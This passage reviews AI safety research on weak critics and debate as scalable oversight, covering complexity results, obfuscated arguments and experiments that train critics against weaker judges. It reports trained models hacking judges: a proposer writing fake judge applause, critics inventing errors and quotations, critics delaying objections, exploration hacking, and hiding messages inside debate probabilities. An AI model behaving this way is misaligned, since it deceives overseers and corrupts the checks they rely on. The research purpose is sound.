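A critic may be useful even if it couldn't have produced the answer itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised the answers of one with 14 billion, which then revised them. The larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. In another pair, the critic solved 40% of 60 competition maths problems by itself, and its advice raised the stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems.

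Some of the improvement probably came from having a second try. Jin and colleagues also found critiques that had led the stronger model to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused them on its other attempts. Even with these bad critiques, at least one of the model's 16 attempts per task was right on 88.0% of the IFEval tasks, compared with 77.8% when it answered without critiques or revision. But on the science questions, the model did slightly worse with the bad critiques than with none.

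The researchers then trained the stronger model to improve without needing the critic at all:

1. The stronger model answers a question several times, and the weak critic comments on each answer.
2. The stronger model revises its answers. The system keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. The stronger model learns to predict, without the critique, the words it would have favoured after reading it. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs, except that here both are the same model.
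4. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

On IFEval, accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still about that high when training ended. On 121 science questions kept out of training, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell to 39.3% after ten. The second step also relies on knowing which revised answers are correct, so the experiment shows that a weak critic can help when someone can check the results, but not that it can supervise work nobody can check.

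### Rewards for confidence and tone

Most of these rewards depend on whether the critique was useful or its verdict correct. A critic can usually earn as much for calling a flaw catastrophic as for calling it minor, if the verdict and the revision are the same. Kim and colleagues' rating-based reward is a partial exception because its constructiveness score penalises judgmental or dismissive critiques, but a polite critique can still exaggerate a flaw.

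*ProCrit* (2026), which concerns sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, does reward the critic's stated confidence. The critic gives the proposer's answer a score s, with higher scores meaning that it is more likely to be right. It earns s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

(1 − s)(1 − 2p).

As with the calibration term in *SEVA*, the critic does best by giving extreme scores, the highest possible when p is above 50% and the lowest when it is below.

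Researchers have better rewards for models that answer questions. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, builds on the Brier-based reward from Damani and colleagues. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of such rewards and reports cases where models hack the reward through the confidence they state.

A developer could adapt this approach to critics by giving each reported flaw 1 point if it is real, then subtracting the Brier score of the critic's confidence that it is real. An honest critic's expected reward for a flaw with probability p of being real would again be p². That is positive even for a very unlikely flaw, so the critic would gain by listing every problem it could think of. Deducting 0.25 points per comment would make a flaw worth reporting only if it was more than 50% likely to be real, and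 deducting 0.04 would lower the threshold to 20%. The developer could deduct less for serious flaws, so that the critic would still mention a 15% chance that a program writes passwords to a log file.

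## Why debate should favour the truth, and where the argument fails

Most of the rewards described so far need an answer key or a rater who can recognise a sound critique. Debate is meant to work without either. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Both see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most useful true things, and the winner gets the reward. Neither model has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

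The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, two models advise a traveller on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no reply that would change the traveller's mind. The traveller never sees a full comparison of the two places, but if both models always choose their strongest reply, a single line of argument is evidence about all the others, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of how good the opening move was.

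A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find this rule unnatural and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has refuted a different one. The rule also needs adjusting for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. For those, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

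### Halving a disputed sum

Suppose Alice reports the total of 1,000 numbers and Bob says it is wrong. The judge can do simple addition but has time to look up only one number on the list. The debate could run as follows:

1. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total.
2. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half and gives two new subtotals, which must add up to the one Bob disputed.
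4. They continue until one number is left, and the judge compares Alice's figure with the list.

This takes about ten rounds, because ten halvings are enough for 1,024 numbers. Say the true total is 48,210 and Alice claims 48,310. She can put the extra 100 in either half or split it between them, but she can't remove it. If she puts it all in entry 731, Bob narrows the dispute to entries 501–1,000, then 501–750, then 626–750, and eventually to entry 731 alone. That entry is 62 in the list, but Alice has to claim it is 162. If her total had been right, she could have given correct subtotals throughout, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he challenged.

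Rhetoric can't help either side at the end of the debate. Bob may call the error catastrophic and Alice may say she is completely certain, but the judge only has to look at entry 731.

Irving and colleagues use the same method on a harder problem, counting the primes below a very large number. Alice says how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob disputes one of her counts. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

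### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that must work in "polynomial time", which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions this judge could settle with different kinds of help:

| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
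| None | Those the judge can answer quickly | P |
| One model offers a solution | Those with a solution the judge can check quickly | NP |
| Two models debate over many rounds | Those that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

The last class includes questions such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, which probably no quick judge can answer alone. The theorem, which Irving and colleagues present only as an analogy, assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It shows that debate need not be limited to what a weak judge can work out alone, but it doesn't show that trained models would debate this way or that people would judge well.

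### What has to hold outside the theorem

The judge has to be reliable on the last step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which ends in one inference about "free functors". A person who has never heard of free functors could still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. People also tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, which is known as belief bias.

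The debaters must also be able to split the dispute into smaller parts. A sum can be split because its subtotals add up, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure debate works when evidence combines in less simple ways. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate still has no good solution for correlated evidence. If five studies support a claim but all use the same faulty dataset, a debate about any one of them may not show the judge that the five count as only one piece of evidence.

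The debaters have to be evenly matched, or at least Bob must be able to find Alice's errors. If he can't tell which half of the list is wrong, he has to guess in every round, and his chance of ending at entry 731 is about one in 1,000.

Finally, training has to reach the game's equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its strategy. Irving and colleagues describe how training might cycle instead. Both models become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

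### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020, Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which can arise even between equally capable debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one containing a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The number is actually the product of two huge primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the divisors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. He knows that one of Alice's two claims is false but not which. He could guess which half contains a divisor, then split that half and guess again, but he would have to guess right about 1,000 times in a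 row to find it. Alice may not know where it is either, in which case questioning her won't help.

Bob could win this case by citing the test, but a long argument about public policy or a large program may offer nothing similar to cite. If Bob can't point to a flaw, he can't beat the argument under the 2018 rules, so a dishonest Alice can at least force a draw. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes in its research agenda that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debates, and that theory therefore gives no reason to expect models to become even approximately honest.

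#### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem let the honest debater do an exponential amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random.

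The debate is about the result of a written procedure, some of whose steps ask for a human judgement. For example, a procedure for checking a literature review might ask a person whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. People's answers vary, so Alice claims that the procedure would approve the review at least two thirds of the time. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the protocol for this case:

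1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out "yes", given the earlier results it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, so neither controls the result.
3. The step comes out "yes" if that result is no higher than Alice's probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples human judgements on that one step, and Alice loses if her figure is too far from their average.
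5. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

The judge's work can be enormous, even though it does not grow with the length of the procedure. It depends on K, which measures how strongly small errors in the human judgements can affect the final result. The judge allows Alice an error of 1/(4d), where d = 150K, and draws 192d² log 100 samples to test her figure. With K = 1, the permitted error is 1/600 and the judge needs more than ten million samples, so in practice the samples would have to come from a model that predicts people's answers.

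This protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice has to go through every step and Bob can run the same procedure to check her. But this also limits its use, because if a claim splits into q subclaims at each of d levels, the debaters have to work through about qᵈ subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls this infeasible in most cases.

#### Prover-estimator debate

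Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different reply in 2025, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the steps:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken.
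4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.
5. The prover gains if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be wrong, and the estimator does best by stating accurate ones.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each a probability of 90%. The prover gains only by picking a subclaim that should have a different probability, and it doesn't know which one to pick. An honest prover that can support all ten gains by picking any of them.

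A dishonest estimator could abuse this freedom to doubt. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. The estimator could reject a correct conclusion while being almost right about every subclaim. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the verdict on the main claim. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable. Giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one, but the protocol would be of little use if this happened often.

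#### Objecting to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, point out two weaknesses in prover-estimator debate. The method guarantees honesty only on average across many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn. In their own protocol, from October 2026, Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a part at random for further debate.

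Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob therefore has a better than one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of her 66 papers at random, even if he knows nothing about the subject. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can therefore object to the argument without first finding an error. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, since an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements shouldn't fail when one of them is wrong.

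They measure this fragility with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If ρ is at most 4 at each level, Bob's chance of catching a false part is at least one in four each time, and over d levels it is at least

1 / ρᵈ.

With three levels of 99 papers each, Bob has a one in 64 chance of catching Alice in a single debate. About 190 repeated debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 items. In the disputed sum, ρ is 2 because an error may be in only one of the two halves. If Bob guesses which half to pursue in each round, his chance of finding the error after ten rounds is one in 1,024.

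Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better in general. Any checker that consults human judgements one at a time, and has no information about how they relate to one another, needs a number of consultations proportional to ρᵈ. Further progress will therefore need assumptions about how people judge that are not yet part of the theory.

A critic could use the same kind of objection. When it can't say which part of a long argument is false, it can show the judge that the conclusion would fail if any one of 50 uncertain claims were false.

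### A safety case built on debate

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. One copy of the system advises developers but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The case makes four claims:

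1. Debate training has brought the system close to the game's equilibrium.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. A system that gives one wrong answer in 1,000 might be acceptable as a research adviser, but not in a role where a single wrong answer could cause a disaster. The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements.

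Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case on this basis yet. The first claim fails if a model avoids trying certain strategies, such as a good counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, because training can't reinforce what the model never tries. They call this exploration hacking and don't know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The second claim depends on a solution to obfuscated arguments and on human judgements that reliably reward correct answers.

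### Judges with a shared blind spot

These protocols treat the judge's answer on the last step as the truth. Suppose the judge of the disputed sum always misreads entry 731 as 162. The judge reads 99.9% of the entries correctly, but Alice can put her whole error in entry 731 and win every time. Bob's honest play helps her, because it leads the dispute to the entry that the judge will misread. A low average error rate does little to prevent this when a debater can choose where the dispute ends.

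In March 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI presented findings that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge, according to FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a 2026 paper in which Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge must be reliable even in the worst case, across all the claims that debaters could steer it towards. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve a bias that the judges share.

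Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among judges as a remedy for belief bias. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and a debater can look for those cases. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, the rewritten arguments moved verdicts towards whichever side used them, which hints at the kind of shared error a debater might find.

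*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats debate as a way to get the result of a much larger procedure, in which people would answer every question that came up, without carrying it out in full. Developers can try to make that procedure more robust by changing when it consults people, whether it includes counterarguments and how it trains judges. Irving expects changes to the debate protocol to solve only part of the problem. In a separate comment, he explains that if people are systematically biased, the full procedure may already give unsafe answers, even before considering the effects of debate training. He gives the example of automated safety research, where organisations plan to use scalable oversight and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

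#### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even with a reliable judge, a debater would still have some ways to influence people. Holland and colleagues point out that Alice can often choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They study a simple version of this freedom in doubly-efficient debate, where the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities. She can raise or lower each probability slightly to convey a message unrelated to the question, and still win. The length of the message can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

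This is a mathematical result about a simplified debate, and it doesn't show that trained models would behave this way. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob look for small errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work. Slanted wording in an ordinary critique would be harder to detect, because there is no correct figure to compare it with.

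### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tested whether models could learn the prover-estimator game. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger models checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its Brier score after every batch of debates and updated the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

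Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also still behaved much like the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

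Guan and Hou compare these results with what the theory assumes:

| The theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator states accurate probabilities | Its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement |
| Small errors in subclaims don't overturn the main claim | Subclaims drifted away from the main claim |
| Each side learns its best reply to the other | The prover barely changed |
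| The final check is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are structural and not a matter of scale, because incentives that work at equilibrium may give too weak a training signal to reach it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models were small and the debates shallow. They acknowledge that larger models might do better. They also didn't plant any hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments. Their provers couldn't divide questions sensibly, so the experiment was still far from the situation the theory describes.

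The experiment does show that a reward with the right equilibrium isn't enough to make training work. Guan and Hou recommend starting with subclaims that a program can check, then training the estimator on a clean set of examples before the two models compete. Researchers have had more success with proposer-critic debate, which doesn't require a tree of subclaims.

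## What critics learn to say when they are trained to win

A critic rewarded according to the judge's verdict can win by finding real flaws or by finding wording that makes the judge reject good answers. Earlier work gave reasons to expect either. Kenton and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) as evidence that training on human approval can produce convincing answers with factual errors. But in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not improve the judges' accuracy. That study assigned each debater an answer to defend, so it could not show whether training would lead a model to choose better answers.

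### Training Gemini against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself, slightly more than the proposer could at first, but the proposer soon overtook it. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

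They tried three arrangements:

- The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is right.
- A critic comments on the solution before the judge decides.
- The proposer also gets to reply to the critic.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The proposer earned the share of verdicts in its favour and the critic earned the remainder, whether or not the answer was right. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, for example, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. One model played both roles with different prompts, and in each role it could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw.

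The highest accuracy that the proposer reached on problems outside its training set depended on the reward:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The last row is a rough ceiling. Using the unrounded figures, the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last ((74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67).

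The two-point gain is small, and it comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The paper gives more weight to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, whereas accuracy held steady with a critic. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays at its peak is more useful than one that must be stopped at the right moment. However, the runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions, so some of the delay in reward hacking may have come from slower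 learning.

#### Measuring a hacked judge

To detect hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)),

where a is the number of right answers accepted, b the number of wrong answers rejected, c the number of wrong answers accepted and d the number of right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

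Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 12 of the wrong ones gives 81 correct verdicts and scores 0.53. Now suppose the proposer learns to win almost every time, so the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The judge still gives 72 correct verdicts, but its score drops to 0.20 because its approval is now weak evidence that an answer is right. In the Gemini experiment, the score fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

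#### Solutions that include their own applause

The proposer that faced no critic learned to write comments as if it were the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in order, over the course of a day. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters might be typed. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive and be typed before any of the others, and answered 128. In fact, letter 9 could arrive later, or the secretary could have typed it already. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and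 summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name although no critic had taken part, and predicted an "easy win". The judge accepted the answer.

Tricks like this can work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer on correct answers, it did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from a judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If they are right, the rhetoric a critic learns on some problems will also carry over easily to new ones.

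### From concessions to bluffs

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It had also learned to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. The nitpicks sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

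The critic's language depended on how much it could write and on how capable the judge was:

| Condition | What the critic did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit | Wrote longer and longer critiques | It won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed |
| Limit of 150 words | Used bold type and emphatic language | It sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held |
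| Weakened judge | Invented quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used capitals | The judge was easy to sway, but the proposer still did better than without a critic |

To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could do little checking of its own. The critic's valid objections were mostly about numbers the proposer had copied wrongly.

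Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with one critique and the ordinary judge. But the proposer, like the critic, turned to bold type and capitals, and it accused the critic of misconduct. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, letting the proposer reply showed no benefit.

Two transcripts show that the wording of a critique reveals little about whether it is true. In one, the proposer was minimising an expression in three positive numbers and based its answer on a value that the numbers could never reach. The critic identified this, and the judge rejected the answer. In the other, the proposer correctly found that x must be 64 or 1/4, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself on a special case that it had handled properly. Both critiques claimed to have found "the single, outcome-changing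 error". That phrase came from the critic's prompt, so the judge could not use it to tell whether a critique was right. The judge reached the right verdict on the second answer by redoing the algebra.

### Why the "Honest Broker" prompt didn't last

In their default prompt, the researchers called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. They told it to explain the one error that changed the result if the answer was wrong, and to confirm the answer if it was right. In an alternative prompt, they told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it couldn't find an error, it should tell the judge which part to examine most carefully, without saying that the solution was right.

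Critics trained with either prompt ended up equally adversarial because of how they were rewarded. A critic earns 1 − r, where r is the share of verdicts favouring the proposer, so confirming a right answer earns close to the lowest possible reward. Suppose the proposer is right and all eight verdicts would favour it if the critic agreed. A critic that agrees earns nothing, but one that complains that the problem doesn't specify real numbers earns 0.125 if this changes one verdict. Training then makes the complaint more likely, regardless of what is written in the prompt about duty.

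Training also overrode some bad instructions. In another test, the researchers told the proposer to hide an error in its solution and give a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training, it ignored the instruction and was about as accurate as a proposer trained with the normal prompt, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

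Training did not correct the critic in the same way. When the researchers told it to mislead a weakened judge, it reported arithmetic errors that did not exist. The judge accepted many of them and gave worse verdicts, though the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. Training had removed the effect of the instruction that reduced a player's rewards, but not of this one, which could increase them. The researchers describe such prompts as a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

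### Limits on length, and what they cost

Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players. They restricted the length of critiques, because the judge favoured long ones, and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. A critic that went over the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning, so it could still investigate a solution at length.

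In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues give another reason the critic had an advantage. It reads the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand whatever the critic comes up with. They see some benefit in this because it forces the proposer to make a very convincing case from the start.

A word limit hampers honest explanations of some errors more than others. The concrete critique of the invoice program, which sorted dates as text, is about 60 words long and would fit within the 100-word limit. An explanation of a subtle mistake that involves several steps of a proof might not. The judge's task made this harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A proposer can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, so a judge that has confirmed the critic's objection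 may still have to solve the problem itself, because the critic has no room to set out the correct solution.

### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

A more direct remedy would be to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a proposer that no longer changed. They trained the critic in two ways, both of which relied on the correct answers:

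- In one version, the critic earned a reward for judging the solution correctly itself.
- In the other, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critique.

The first critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, while the second improved only slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the first result suggests that recognising wrong answers was not the second critic's main difficulty. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it can classify answers better than the judge can alone. The second critic's slow progress suggests that this ability may not be enough for training to go well.

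Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too noisy to provide a clear signal, or too hard to persuade. In one noisy example from their transcripts, the judge was checking an answer of 1,024. It miscalculated a root, stated that 1,024 was the known solution, and then found that 1,024 didn't satisfy the conditions. It eventually gave the right verdict, but a critic could have learned little from its reasoning.

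Under this reward, the critic has to support right answers as well as attack wrong ones, whereas in ordinary debate it only attacks. Kenton and colleagues think it is considerably easier to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

### A judge that rejects right answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic increasingly hacked the judge, yet the proposer kept improving. Its researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on harder problems from MATH, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer of two versions, the proposer could reply to the critique, and the critic then had the last word.

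The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version, it also learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct, then call it wrong after the proposer had made its only reply. The proposer therefore saw no criticism until it could no longer respond.

After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts in the longer version became much less accurate, mainly because the judge was rejecting correct answers. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. The researchers blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last.

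Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the weaker judge it rose further than it did without a critic. This was possible because training compared several answers to the same problem and reinforced those that received above-average reward. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects four out of five right answers, but a right answer is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic's attacks led the judge to accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. If the judge accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, training would make the proposer worse.

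These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the problems and that its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues believe their own experiment is more realistic because neither role was close to its ceiling. It isn't clear which difference between the experiments explains why an unrestricted Gemini critic ruined the proposer's accuracy while the Qwen critic did not.

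### Selecting the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict what debate training would do. Its researchers imitated training by selecting among samples, without changing any model:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each solution with each critique and estimates the probability that the solution is right.
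3. For each solution, the researchers give more weight to the critiques that lower this probability the most.
4. They then give more weight to the solutions that hold up best against those critiques, and calculate how often such solutions are right.

The method is called best-of-n, because it is equivalent to drawing n samples at random and keeping the one that does best. If N samples are ranked from worst to best, the probability of ending up with the one in position k is

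(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 critiques and n = 10, the most damaging one has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if the researchers picked a critique at random. Adding 20 replies to each critique required more than 50,000 model responses per question, which cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

Without a critic, selecting programs the judge rated highly made them less likely to be correct. With a critic, it made them more likely to be correct. But using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones barely changed how often the selected programs were correct. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive, because noise could have hidden small benefits and harder selection among programs might have made a stronger critic necessary. A follow-up comment on its post reports that averaging the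 judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one mostly added little.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In their preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn did no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. In *RLAC*, the proposer learned how to get past a fixed critic, but it has no chance to do so under best-of-n, which treats every question separately.

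#### A counterexample with the wrong number

Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the most damaging critiques contained a numerical counterexample. One of these tasks was to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. One critic tried several other cases, said each time that the formula was "accidentally" right, and insisted that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. When another critic claimed that the answer for a centre with two neighbours is 4, while the formula gives 6, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

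The formula does fail in that case, but the answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and one to return. From the centre it then has an even chance of reaching the other neighbour, and each failure adds two steps, so it needs three more on average. The second critic had found a real counterexample but got the arithmetic wrong, and the judge was completely convinced. The first critic had worked out the same case and got 6, which made the faulty formula look correct. Both critics argued for the right verdict, but the judge found the second more convincing because of a precise claim that was false.

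On another programming question, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting among them made the result worse.

#### False starts

To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics had to think aloud in front of the judge. They often accused the proposer of a flaw, realised it wasn't one, and moved on to another. When such a critic did find a real error, its earlier claims had already made the judge suspicious. The prompt probably made this worse by forbidding critics to hedge or concede. A judge is more likely to believe a critic's remaining objection if the critic can discard the failed ones in private.

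### Does the critic have to be honest?

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues defend their lawyer-like critic on the grounds that developers discard its critiques after training. They want the proposer's answer to face the strongest available attack. A lying critic serves that purpose as long as flawed answers are easier to attack than sound ones. The proposers that improved while their critics bluffed are evidence for this view.

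A critic's lies could corrupt the verdicts on which the proposer trains. The experiments tested this, with mixed results. The proposer's accuracy held up despite a critic that invented errors and a judge that rejected many right answers, but it collapsed when the Gemini critic could write as much as it liked. The researchers saw the collapse because they had the answers, and it would be hard to notice on a task without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound reasoning on subjective tasks. In the post, they suggest using a more powerful judge that plays no part in training as a stand-in for the truth.

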